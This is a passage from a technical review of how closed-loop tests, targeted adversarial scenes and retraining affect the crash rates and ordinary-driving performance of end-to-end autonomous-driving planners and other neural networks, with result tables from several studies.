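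The researchers chose 14 nuScenes recordings, removed the moving road users and placed one vehicle on a collision course with the self-driving car. If the car keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. In stationary scenarios, the other vehicle blocks the lane, so the car can brake or steer around it. In frontal scenarios, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane, and the car has to swerve to avoid a crash because braking only softens the impact. In side scenarios, a vehicle crosses the car's path. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, direction and speed.

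A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score depends on the speed of the impact:

score = 4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / reference speed)

The reference speed is the speed at which the car would have crashed if it had done nothing. If the reference speed is 15 metres per second and the car brakes to 6 metres per second before impact, the score is 4 × (1 − 6/15) = 2.4.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD with and without a correction step that shifts the planned path away from detected vehicles. They also tested a simple rule that used UniAD's perception and braked whenever an object was less than two seconds ahead. The table shows the percentage of runs with a collision.

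| Driver | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 |
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

In open-loop tests on the original recordings, the same planners had collision rates of only 0.21% (UniAD) and 0.11% (VAD) at three seconds. Those recordings contain no emergencies, so the low rates show only that the planners can follow ordinary traffic. The braking rule worked with stationary vehicles, which shows that UniAD usually detected the obstacle and that the fault was in its planning.

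Unlike the collision rate, the score reflects crash speed. The braking rule and the corrected UniAD crashed about equally often, but the rule averaged 2.65 and UniAD only 1.84, because the rule's crashes happened at lower speeds.

NeuroNCAP has no pedestrians or rain, and the other vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the ego vehicle does. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the fixed path by recording how the planner drives in a trial run, then choosing the attacking vehicle's path. UniAD and VAD scored much lower against these attackers than in ordinary traffic.

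### CriticalScenes and the planner that got worse on paper

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two planners on generated emergencies and tested them on NeuroNCAP. They started from 53 nuScenes scenes, reconstructed so that individual vehicles could be moved. For each emergency, their program picks a point on the ego vehicle's future path and plans a route that brings another vehicle there at the same moment as the ego vehicle. It then computes a path that avoids the crash by swerving or braking, and uses that path as the label. If no moving vehicle can reach the point, the program can place a stationary one there.

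The program found a feasible route in 979 of 1,060 attempts. The researchers selected 259 of these for rendering and kept 188 after quality checks. They used 100 for training and 20 from other source scenes for testing. The experiment tests training on dangerous situations in general more than training on a particular model's failures, because the researchers did not choose emergencies based on whether a planner failed them.

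The researchers mixed the 100 generated scenarios with 100 ordinary nuScenes scenes, so 48% of the images were generated. They fine-tuned only the motion and planning layers of UniAD and SparseDrive. SparseDrive starts planning from a fixed set of candidate paths, and the researchers added nine evasive paths to the original 18.

| Measure | UniAD before | UniAD after | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after |
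|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 error at 3 s, held-out emergencies | 16.77 m | 1.99 m | 1.97 m | 2.39 m |
| Open-loop collision rate at 3 s, held-out emergencies | 9.64% | 3.63% | 10.82% | 7.69% |
| L2 error at 3 s, ordinary nuScenes driving | 1.77 m | 1.73 m | 0.95 m | 1.62 m |
| NeuroNCAP runs with a collision | 66.7% | 65.2% | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| NeuroNCAP score | 1.82 | 1.94 | 3.00 | 3.96 |

UniAD's L2 error fell sharply, while SparseDrive's rose. In closed-loop tests, however, UniAD's performance hardly changed, and SparseDrive had 46.5% fewer collisions. The open-loop collision rate, which counts planned positions that overlap another road user, fell for both planners, by 62% for UniAD and 29% for SparseDrive. Judging by either open-loop metric, you would wrongly conclude that UniAD had benefited more.

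SparseDrive's larger L2 error may only mean that it avoided crashes without following the single reference path. UniAD's large initial error probably has another cause. Its plans were on average 7.18 metres from the reference path after one second. Even emergency braking changes a car's position by less than 5 metres in that time, so a failure to brake or swerve can't explain the error. UniAD may have misjudged the car's speed or reacted badly to something in the generated data. If so, much of the 88% improvement could come from adapting to that data rather than from learning to avoid crashes.

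UniAD's closed-loop results were also uneven. Collisions with stationary vehicles fell from 33.1% to 23.1% of runs, but frontal collisions rose from 90.2% to 94.0% and side collisions from 76.8% to 78.4%. The overall collision rate fell by 1.5 points, which is small enough to be chance. SparseDrive crashed less often in all three types of scenario. Its collision rate fell from 56.3% to 19.7% with stationary vehicles, from 69.0% to 50.6% in frontal scenarios and from 32.8% to 14.4% in side scenarios.

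The researchers also tested SparseDrive with the nine extra paths but no further training. Its collision rate rose to 57.0%, so the extra paths alone did not cause the improvement. Better detection of the other vehicle is also unlikely to explain it, since SparseDrive detected that vehicle in 96.7% of observations, up only slightly from 93.5%.

Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive gained more because it had ready-made evasive paths to choose from, whereas UniAD had to learn the new behaviour entirely by changing its weights. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Fine-tuning SparseDrive on the same data with only its original 18 paths would test it. If its collision rate still fell to around 28%, the extra paths could not be the reason.

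The choice of checkpoint also favours SparseDrive. Its closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five training epochs, so the researchers used that version for all its results. If they chose it using NeuroNCAP, the 28.2% is somewhat optimistic, because they selected and evaluated the model on the same test. Picking the best of five versions is unlikely to explain a drop of 24.5 points, but the decline after epoch 2 suggests that the gain depends on when training stops. The paper describes no such selection for UniAD, which might also have done better at an earlier epoch.

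SparseDrive's L2 error on ordinary driving rose by 71%. It may now drive worse in normal traffic or just follow different but equally safe paths. Its open-loop collision rate on the same scenes rose from 0.23% to 0.34%, which is a reason for concern but doesn't show which explanation is right. Only a closed-loop test in ordinary traffic could show that, and the paper doesn't include one.

### Which measures can support a claim about reliability?

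MSE and L2 error can support a claim that a model predicts recorded driving more accurately, as with the 46% improvement that Tian and colleagues found in simulated rain. Researchers can also use these measures to reject bad models before running a slower closed-loop test. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

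Supporting a claim about crashes requires counting crashes in closed-loop tests, on scenarios that the developers did not use to train the model or choose a checkpoint. The results should also include impact speed and the share of the route completed.

Reliability also depends on how often each situation occurs, and every NeuroNCAP run is an emergency. If one trip in 10,000 led to such an emergency, there would be 100 in a million trips, and SparseDrive's improvement would prevent about 25 crashes. But if the same fine-tuning caused one extra crash in every 40,000 ordinary trips, it would add about 25 crashes and cancel the benefit. Detecting such a small increase would take far more than the 2,000 runs in the NeuroNCAP test.

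The experiments with hostile traffic by Liu and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues come closer to measuring reliability, because they also counted collisions in ordinary scenes. Each used only about 100 test scenes, which was enough to detect large changes in the collision rate but not the rare additional crashes that would matter on real roads.

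## Do error-inducing inputs help more than other added data?

A model's own failures are sometimes better training data than the same number of other scenes. In a 2026 experiment, adding 50 scenes aimed at a planner's weaknesses roughly halved its collisions in closed-loop tests. Dangerous scenes not aimed at a planner's weaknesses helped one planner considerably and another hardly at all. But in a simulated aircraft-taxiing system, adding failures worked worse than adding ordinary images.

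### What a fair comparison needs

The DeepTest experiment had no comparison model trained on an equal amount of other data, so it could not show whether the choice of images mattered. A fair test needs two such models, trained the same way and with labels from the same source. One should be trained on more ordinary driving data, and the other on difficult scenes chosen without regard to the model's failures.

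*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* compares ways of enlarging a set of 1,500 synthetic road images used to train a car detector. The researchers measured the detector's precision, the share of its detections that were actually cars, on a mixed set of failures. Adding 750 images that the detector had got wrong raised precision from 64% to between 77% and 80%, depending on the method used to find them. Cropping, flipping and blurring existing images raised it only to 70%. However, the researchers did not test adding 750 new ordinary images from the same generator, so the advantage may come from adding new images of any kind.

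In *Unleashing Generalization of End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Controllable Long Video Generation*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the planner UniAD on generated videos and measured its collision rate in open-loop tests, averaged over predicted time steps. The rate fell from 0.33% to 0.27% with 972 cases resembling the planner's failures, and to 0.29% with 14,065 random cases. This suggests that choosing cases by failure reduces the amount of data needed, but the difference of 0.02 percentage points is only about one frame in a validation set of roughly 6,000. Adding more real data raised the rate by 0.04 points, so the smaller difference could easily be chance.

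*CorrectAD* (2025) controlled for the effect of extra training by randomly duplicating training samples, which did not improve the planner. Matching generated data to the planner's failures further improved its open-loop scores.

### Why the planners crashed

Seyam and colleagues ran a more complete comparison on two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, with closed-loop results from NeuroNCAP. They first checked whether the planners had detected the vehicles they hit. A vehicle counted as detected if the planner picked it up in at least 50% of the observations between 5 and 35 metres. By this standard, SparseDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.8% of its collisions and DiffusionDrive in 95.9%. DiffusionDrive's share stayed between 89% and 98% for thresholds from 30% to 70%.

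The shares are high partly because DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 93% of all runs, including those without a crash. In the side scenarios, it detected the vehicle every time but crashed in half of the runs. A planner can detect a car but get its speed or direction wrong, so the result doesn't show that everything before the planning layers worked.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a lower figure for recorded driving. Of 445 samples in which SparseDrive's planned path led to a collision, the planner had detected the object in 80.4% and missed it in 13.0%. The rest involved object types that the standard detection test does not cover. Planning errors still account for most of the collisions, but missed objects seem to matter more in these recordings than in NeuroNCAP's staged emergencies.

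### Aiming an attack at one planner

A search program that tailors scenes to a particular planner needs information about how a small change in the attacker's motion would change the planner's response. These planners take camera images as input, so each candidate scene would first have to be rendered as video. Rendering one scene takes about 1.4 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). Seyam and colleagues estimate that a search that rendered every candidate would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours.

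They avoided this cost by building a stand-in for each planner, which they call a surrogate. It contains an exact copy of the planner's planning layers. In place of the layers that process camera images, it has a small network called an adapter, which reads a top-down description of the vehicles, the lanes and the ego vehicle's motion. Training changes only the adapter, to reduce this quantity:

loss = |adapter's features − planner's features|² + 0.1 × |stand-in's path − planner's path|²

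The features are the numbers that the planner's camera layers pass to its planning layers. If the adapter produces nearly the same features, the stand-in will plan nearly the same path. The search program can then calculate how each change in the attacker's steering or acceleration would affect that path, without rendering anything.

The stand-ins were useful but imperfect copies of the real planners. On ordinary recordings, the path predicted by SparseDrive's stand-in differed from SparseDrive's by an average of 0.62 metres, about as much as SparseDrive's path differed from the human driver's. When a stand-in predicted a collision, the real planner also collided 60% of the time for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive. Each stand-in missed over 40% of its planner's collisions.

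The search steered the attacker towards the path the stand-in was planning and timed the approach so that both vehicles would reach the same point at the same time. On its own, such a search tends to find the same attack repeatedly, so the researchers used MAP-Elites, which sorts attacks into a grid and keeps the closest attack in each cell. They sorted the attacks by angle of approach and time gap at contact. This broadened the search but did not guarantee a varied training set, because only the closest attack from each recorded scene was included.

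A similar search produced the labels. It tried escape paths that ranged from braking to accelerating and from left to right, and chose the one with the most clearance. The program allowed a one-second reaction delay and kept an attack only if at least one path stayed 4 metres or more from the attacker. This removed 15% of the attacks and served the same purpose as the survivability test of Mei and colleagues. A video generator then rendered 50 scenes for each planner as 5.4-second clips from six cameras.

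Many of the finished scenes did not make the planner crash. The original SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes, and the original DiffusionDrive in 26. The scenes without a crash could still be useful for training, because the label's path may leave more clearance than the planner's did.

### Fifty targeted scenes against fifty others

Seyam and colleagues also fine-tuned both planners on three other sets of 50 scenes, using the same video generator and training recipe. In the recovery scenes, the car had strayed from its recorded path and had to return, with no attacker present. The scripted scenes put a stationary or oncoming vehicle on the car's route. The untargeted adversarial scenes sent another vehicle close to the car's recorded path, regardless of what the planner would do.

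The table shows the NeuroNCAP collision rate, based on the share of test runs with a collision. For fine-tuned planners, it shows the mean and standard deviation across three training runs.

| Added scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery | 23.8% ± 2.5 | 34.7% ± 3.7 |
| Scripted threats | 17.9% ± 1.0 | 34.3% ± 1.5 |
| Untargeted adversarial | 19.1% ± 0.9 | 38.8% ± 4.5 |
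| Targeted | 12.2% ± 0.8 | 19.2% ± 4.6 |

Targeted scenes gave the lowest collision rate for both planners, but they mattered much more for DiffusionDrive. It got only 3.2 of its 18.3 points of improvement from scripted threats and nothing from untargeted adversarial scenes. SparseDrive got 10.1 of its 15.8 points from scripted threats alone. Similarly, the emergencies used by Theocharous and colleagues were not aimed at SparseDrive's failures either, but still cut its collisions by nearly half. The final rates in the two papers are not comparable, because SparseDrive started at 52.7% in one and 28.0% in the other.

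The advantage of targeted scenes came mostly from side scenarios, where SparseDrive's NeuroNCAP score, which also reflects impact speed, was 4.91 out of 5 with targeted scenes, 4.14 with scripted ones and 3.71 with untargeted ones. In frontal scenarios, targeted scenes gave the lowest score, 4.01, compared with 4.13 for scripted scenes and 4.28 for untargeted ones.

No group was fine-tuned on ordinary driving alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra training itself contributed. The recovery results suggest that it contributed little, since those planners received the same amount of training and improved by only 4.2 and 2.8 points. Although the number of scenes was equal, searching for targeted attacks took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, enough to render 21 more scripted scenes. Those scenes probably wouldn't close DiffusionDrive's 15-point gap, but they might narrow SparseDrive's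 5.7-point gap.

### How much of the gain came from better labels?

The sets also differed in how they were labelled, so the table does not isolate the effect of scene choice. Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned DiffusionDrive on the same scripted scenes with three types of label. The collision rate was 34.3% with paths from an expert program, 33.1% when every label was full braking, and 30.8% with computed escape paths.

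Better labels therefore account for 3.5 points of the 15.1-point gap between scripted and targeted scenes, which leaves 11.6 points for the scenes themselves. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs for the two new labels, so the 2.3-point difference between braking and escape paths may be due to chance. Braking did almost as well as escape paths partly because each test had only one attacker and no cross traffic.

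Labels may matter even more for the untargeted adversarial scenes. Each scene's label was the recorded path, which passes close to the attacker without reacting to it. A planner trained on such paths learns to hold its course near a threat, which could explain why DiffusionDrive did not improve. The researchers didn't try labeling these scenes with escape paths, so the result is weak evidence about whether untargeted scenes could work.

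The same data looked excellent in Challenger, an open-loop test with similar scenes and the same kind of reference path. DiffusionDrive's collision rate there fell from 1.67% to 0.63% after training on untargeted scenes and to 1.02% after training on targeted ones.

### Swapping scenes between planners

Seyam and colleagues then trained each planner on the scenes aimed at the other. This is the best-controlled test of targeting, because both sets of scenes came from the same method and had the same kind of labels. The table shows the resulting NeuroNCAP collision rates.

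| Scenes aimed at | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Each planner did best with its own set of scenes. If one set had simply contained better scenes, both planners should have done better with it. For each planner, all three training runs with its own scenes scored higher than all three with the other planner's scenes, which would happen by chance 1 time in 20 if the choice of set made no difference. However, the researchers generated only one set of scenes per planner, so the variation between runs does not reflect luck in generating the scenes.

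SparseDrive improved by 12.3 points when it trained on scenes optimised against DiffusionDrive, compared with 15.8 points when it trained on its own. DiffusionDrive improved by only 6.7 points with SparseDrive's scenes, compared with 18.3 with its own, and its collision rate of 30.8% was the same as with scripted threats and escape-path labels. For DiffusionDrive, then, attacks optimised against another planner helped no more than simple scripts.

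Part of the benefit may come from the types of attack. Attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on approaches, whereas attacks on SparseDrive were more evenly mixed. A developer who knew that DiffusionDrive handled cut-ins badly could script some without a stand-in or a search. If training on scripted cut-ins brought the collision rate close to 19%, finding the general weakness would be enough, but if the rate stayed near 30%, the precise motion of each attacker would matter too.

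Seyam and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence covers only two planners and one closed-loop simulator. Every training scene has a single attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. They also argue that the measured benefit of targeting is a lower bound, because a more accurate stand-in would find failures that theirs missed. That is plausible, but the extra failures might be less useful for training than those already found.

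### An aircraft system that did better with ordinary data

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) had less success with targeting in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, a study of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the plane's direction and its distance from the centreline. A conventional controller uses those estimates to steer.

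The researchers ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator for 30 seconds at a time, with the plane starting up to 8 metres from the centreline. A run passed if the plane came within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and stayed there. The original system passed 55% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. It did badly in the early morning, when the plane's shadow was in view, and where a second runway crossed the first and hid its markings. The researchers repeated some of the failed runs, giving the controller exact positions instead of the network's estimates, and the plane passed every time. These failures therefore came from perception, unlike most of the planners' crashes.

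Fremont and colleagues first trained new networks from scratch on datasets of the same size as the original. They then continued training one of these networks for 20 epochs with 20% more images of three kinds.

| Training data | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Original data | 55% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% |
| New set, evenly spread conditions | 83% |
| New set, weighted towards weak stretches of runway | 86% |
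| Random set plus 20% more random images | 85% |
| Random set plus 20% failures found by a search | 82% |
| Random set plus 20% images of the intersection | 73% |

Most of the improvement, 27 points, came from replacing the original data with images from a broad range of conditions. Giving extra weight to the intersection and the start of the runway added 3 or 4 points, although the network then did worse on the rest of the runway.

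The last three rows are the fairest test of adding failures, because the starting network, the number of added images and the amount of extra training were the same. Adding random images raised the pass rate from 82% to 85%. Adding failures found by a search left it at 82%, and adding images of the intersection lowered it to 73%.

The 73% result is not simply due to too many images of the intersection. In the random set, 10% of the images came from the 200 metres of runway around it. Adding 20 images of the intersection for every 100 already in the set raised this share to 25%. The weighted set had the same share, but the network trained on it passed 86% of runs. That network was trained from scratch, and its training set included more images of the start of the runway. Either difference could have helped. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so chance may also have contributed.

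### Why did failures help the planners but not the aircraft?

The most likely reason is that TaxiNet's ordinary data contained far more of what the training set lacked than the driving logs did. TaxiNet's random images included every time of day, type of weather and part of the runway, so adding more of them also added more difficult cases. Emergencies are so rare in driving logs that 50 more ordinary clips would probably include none. Extra ordinary data comes closer to matching the benefit of added failures when it contains the same problems.

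The failures added to TaxiNet's data were also very similar to each other. The search that found them used earlier failures to choose new positions, and about 95% of the positions it chose were between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced the toolkit used in the taxiing study, notes that searches of this kind find similar failures efficiently, while searches that ignore earlier results are better at finding varied ones. Seyam and colleagues took each attack from a different recorded scene, so their small set was more varied.

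How much the added data helps also depends on the kind of error. The runway markings were hidden at the intersection, so the image may not have contained enough information to locate the centreline, however many examples the network was trained on. The planners had usually detected the attacker and needed to learn how to respond. Fine-tuning only their planning layers also avoided damaging their perception.

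Finally, the tests cover different situations. Fremont and colleagues tested the aircraft along the whole runway, so a network that improved at the intersection but got worse elsewhere could score lower overall. NeuroNCAP contains only emergencies, which may make targeted data look better than it would in a test with a realistic mix of situations.

### Choosing which failures to train on

Research on image classifiers suggests that training on all of the thousands of failures a developer might find is often a poor choice. In *MODE*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2018) looked for the features inside a network that lead it to the wrong answer. If a network often misreads other digits as a 1, their method compares the features active when it correctly recognises a 1 with those active when it mistakes another digit for a 1. The method then selects new images of 1s that lack the misleading features,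 whether or not the network misclassifies them.

The researchers added 500 selected images and 1,500 random ones to the training data of one digit-recognition network, and its accuracy on the digit 1 rose from 81% to 91%. Training on all the misclassified 1s instead lowered accuracy to 77%. The researchers found that the selected images should make up only about a quarter of the added data. At 45%, accuracy rose quickly and then fell as the network overfit the new images.

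The fairest comparison in the paper covers recognising faces, detecting glasses and estimating age. For each network, the researchers took 1,000 images from the same reserve of photographs, either with their selection method or at random. The networks trained on selected images were 4 to 14 percentage points more accurate than those trained on random ones. The gain came from understanding the failures and choosing suitable examples, rather than from adding the failures themselves.

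Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, chose images for which a classifier was uncertain and which also differed from one another. They measured uncertainty with this formula:

uncertainty = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to class i. If it assigns 0.5 to each of two classes, the uncertainty is 0.5, whereas probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.02. To measure variety, the method describes each image by a list of features and calculates the volume these lists span together. Two nearly identical images span almost no volume, so the search is unlikely to select both.

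The researchers used DeepGD to choose 300 images for retraining six classifiers, then tested the classifiers on altered images that none of them had trained on. DeepGD improved accuracy more than three other selection methods in every case, but it beat the next best by only 0.07 to 2.74 percentage points. These results show that selecting for variety as well as uncertainty helps more than selecting for uncertainty alone. The test did not include 300 randomly chosen images, so how much better either approach is than random selection remains unknown.

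Neither study tested a driving model. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used images of digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects. Their uncertainty formula needs class probabilities, so it would not work on a steering model that outputs a single angle. DiffusionDrive scores several candidate paths before choosing one, so a developer could try a similar measure there, but a planner can give a high score to a path that leads to a crash.

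## Does ordinary driving get worse?

Retraining can make ordinary driving worse, and the risk depends on what developers add to the data. Training against small, deliberate pixel changes usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. In a 2022 simulator study, strong training of this kind left every steering model unable to drive safely, while most normally trained models completed all their runs in familiar conditions. Retraining on dangerous traffic has done less damage, and in several experiments it reduced collisions in ordinary traffic. But emergencies are so rare that a tiny rise in ordinary crashes could cancel the benefit, and current tests are too small to detect such a rise.

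### Three ways retraining can do harm

Retraining can teach a model to ignore cues that are useful but fragile. In an invented example, a model has to tell left bends from right bends. The lane markings alone give the right answer on 90% of images. The road surface is also slightly brighter on the inside of a bend, by one step on a scale of 0 to 255, and a model that uses both cues is right on 95%. An attack that changes each pixel by up to two steps can reverse the brightness cue, which drops the model's accuracy to 60%. Adversarial training leads the model to use only the markings, so it is right on 90% of images with or without an attack. This makes it more robust, but its error rate on ordinary images doubles from 5% to 10%.

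A model can also forget what it learned earlier, because it uses the same weights in every situation. A change that reduces the error on new examples can increase it on old ones, especially if the new training data includes few old examples. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

A model can learn to brake or swerve unnecessarily. If nearly every van waiting at a side street in the training data pulls out, the model can get a low training error by braking for all of them. On real streets most waiting vans stay put, and a car that brakes hard for each one risks being hit from behind.

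### A robot trained against small changes to its inputs

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) measured the loss in ordinary performance on a physical robot that followed a person from about a metre away. One network recognised the hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. Another used lidar readings to choose between seven movements, such as forward, backward and stay.

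The researchers trained one version of the gesture network normally and two to resist attacks too small for a person to notice. They tested each version in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off.

| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on training images, with that change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Wrong switches |
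|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 step | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 steps | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The version trained against two-step changes made nine times as many errors as the normal one. The one-step version lost 5.6 points of accuracy but made no more errors than the normal one on the robot, so seven scenarios may be too few to reveal a moderate loss.

The two-step version also remained unreliable under attack. It classified 32.5% of its attacked training images correctly, less than the roughly 45% it would have scored by always answering "idle", the most common class. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers, which may have left the network unable to learn the harder task.

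For the lidar network, Lechner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the robot would never drive into an object directly ahead. They defined safety zones, which are sets of lidar readings where any forward command is wrong, and minimised this quantity:

loss = average error on recorded examples + λ × average of the worst error in each zone

Here λ sets the weight given to the zones. The researchers calculated an upper limit on the worst error in each zone, so that limit holds for every reading in the zone. Ordinary adversarial training gives no such guarantee, because it tests only the changes its search finds.

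The normally trained network passed all seven driving scenarios. Networks trained with increasingly strict safety zones passed five, four and none. But altered lidar readings could make the normally trained network output a decision to drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The networks trained with safety zones were immune to this attack.

The two networks also failed in different ways. The gesture network's extra errors were transient, meaning isolated mistakes among correct answers, and occurred in all seven scenarios. The lidar network's errors were conditional, meaning confined to one kind of situation. With the two less strict sets of zones, it failed only while moving forward, in scenarios such as going around boxes or through a narrow hallway. This suggests that it had begun to avoid nearby objects too much.

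The paper includes a proof that safety-zone training tends to cause conditional errors. The proof in effect assumes that the error on ordinary data cannot fall below the limit that training enforces inside the zones, so it helps predict where errors will occur, but not how many there will be.

### Larger networks reduce the cost

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods had removed the problem. They tried larger networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

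This time the tasks included driving. The networks learned from a human driver to predict the road's curvature and then steered a car in VISTA, a closed-loop simulator. The training data came from summer and winter. Each network drove 100 runs in each of four conditions (summer, winter, autumn and night), and a run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

Most normally trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs. Under strong adversarial training, the larger network and the vision transformer crashed less often than the original design, but none of the networks could drive safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. This is evidence against the idea that resistance to pixel attacks carries over to new conditions, although Zhang and colleagues found that some of it carried over to frost, snow and noise in open-loop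 tests.

The results for gestures were more encouraging. The researchers retrained all the layers this time, repeated each training run five times, and measured ordinary accuracy on 459 newly collected images. The attack in the last column could change each pixel by up to eight steps.

| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Normal | 93.5% | 2.3% |
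| ResNet50 | Changes of up to 2 steps | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| Small vision transformer | Normal | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Normal | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Changes of up to 2 steps | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| Large vision transformer | Changes of up to 8 steps | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Large vision transformer | Up to 8 steps, with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Compared with normal training, AWP made the large transformer far more robust without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images. That accuracy rose by 3 points, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. But a developer who cared only about ordinary images would choose the small transformer, which was 5.2 points more accurate. The large transformer trained with AWP also fell just short of the 90% accuracy that the researchers considered necessary for the robot, based on the earlier physical tests.

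Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the benefits by an order of magnitude. The gap was smaller in their lidar test. At the middle level of strictness, making the network about 16 times larger raised accuracy by 2.2 points, but the safety requirement still lowered it by 6.7 points, about three times as much. Both papers studied very small input changes or strict guarantees, so their results provide little evidence about retraining on fog or dangerous traffic.

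### Better answers about traffic, fewer objects noticed

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured forgetting in vision-language models that developers had fine-tuned on driving data. They showed each model 1,000 images of rare scenes and asked it to name the important objects. Another language model gave 1 point for an object that the answer clearly identified, half a point for a vague mention and nothing for an omission. They then calculated:

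knowledge retention = average score after fine-tuning / average score before

ImpromptuVLA-7B, a driving model fine-tuned from a general-purpose one, scored 32.2 out of 100 on this test. The original model scored 47.7, so ImpromptuVLA-7B retained 67.5% of the original model's score. The same fine-tuning raised its score on questions about traffic from 31.0 to 46.3, so a developer who tested only those questions would have missed the loss.

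The test evaluates written answers, so some of the decline could come from shorter answers rather than worse vision. The result shows that fine-tuning for driving can erode a model's knowledge of rare objects. It doesn't show whether training on failures erodes it more, because the added data was general driving data.

### Regression faults

A model's average performance can improve while its performance on individual cases gets worse. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, call these cases regression faults, after the software term for a feature that an update breaks. Their example used computer network traffic, not driving data. A neural network classified sessions as clean or as attacks. They trained it on 40% of a dataset, then retrained it with another 40% added, and tested both versions on the same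 170,603 sessions.

Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the new version misclassified 784 sessions that the first version had classified correctly. Those sessions make up less than 0.5% of the test set but nearly half of the roughly 1,700 remaining errors. The researchers had added more ordinary data rather than failures, so regression faults can follow any retraining. Some of the 784 may be due to chance, since two networks trained on the same data also disagree on some cases. Training a second network on only the original 40% of the data would have shown how many.

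Bloomfield and colleagues point out that retraining poses a particular danger for cars with backup systems. Suppose a lidar sometimes misses dark vehicles and the camera network detects them. If retraining makes the camera network better on average but worse at detecting dark vehicles, both systems now miss the same ones, and the car as a whole may be less safe.

### Avoiding collisions by driving slowly

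A car can avoid some collisions by driving more slowly. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares driving models trained on different attacks. In hostile test scenes, a model trained against simple scripted attackers collided in 33% of runs, compared with 44% for a model trained without attackers. But the model trained against attackers also drove 32% more slowly and completed 50% of its route on average, compared with 62% for the other model.

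The scripted attackers may have been too aggressive. They hit a driver trained by reinforcement learning in 66% of scenes, compared with 28% for SAGE's attackers. This fits Mei and colleagues' warning that unavoidable attacks push a model towards overcautious driving.

The model trained with SAGE faced mild, infrequent attacks at first, then gradually stronger and more frequent ones, with ordinary scenes in between. It collided in 31% of runs, completed 69% of its route, and drove slightly faster than the model trained without attackers. The paper also reports that it did best overall in replays of ordinary traffic. SAGE's attacks were also more realistic, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradual schedule contributed.

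Evidence on CAT, the adaptive attack method, is mixed. In the SAGE study, the model trained with CAT drove 22% more slowly than the one trained without attackers and completed less of its route. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, CAT slightly increased the share of the route completed.

### Why some models improve in ordinary traffic

In several experiments, ordinary driving did not get worse. Training with AlignADV reduced collisions in ordinary scenes by 37%. Liu and colleagues also found fewer collisions, and routes did not get shorter. Shen and colleagues' method of training on altered images raised average accuracy on clean images by 0.9 points.

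Practice with hostile drivers can also help in ordinary traffic, which contains milder versions of the same conflicts, such as a car that merges a little too close. These models also had a lot of room to improve, since they collided in 14% to 19% of ordinary scenes before adversarial training. The results may not apply to commercial systems, because a model that already drives well in normal traffic has less to gain from the extra practice and more performance to lose.

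### Do the usual precautions work?

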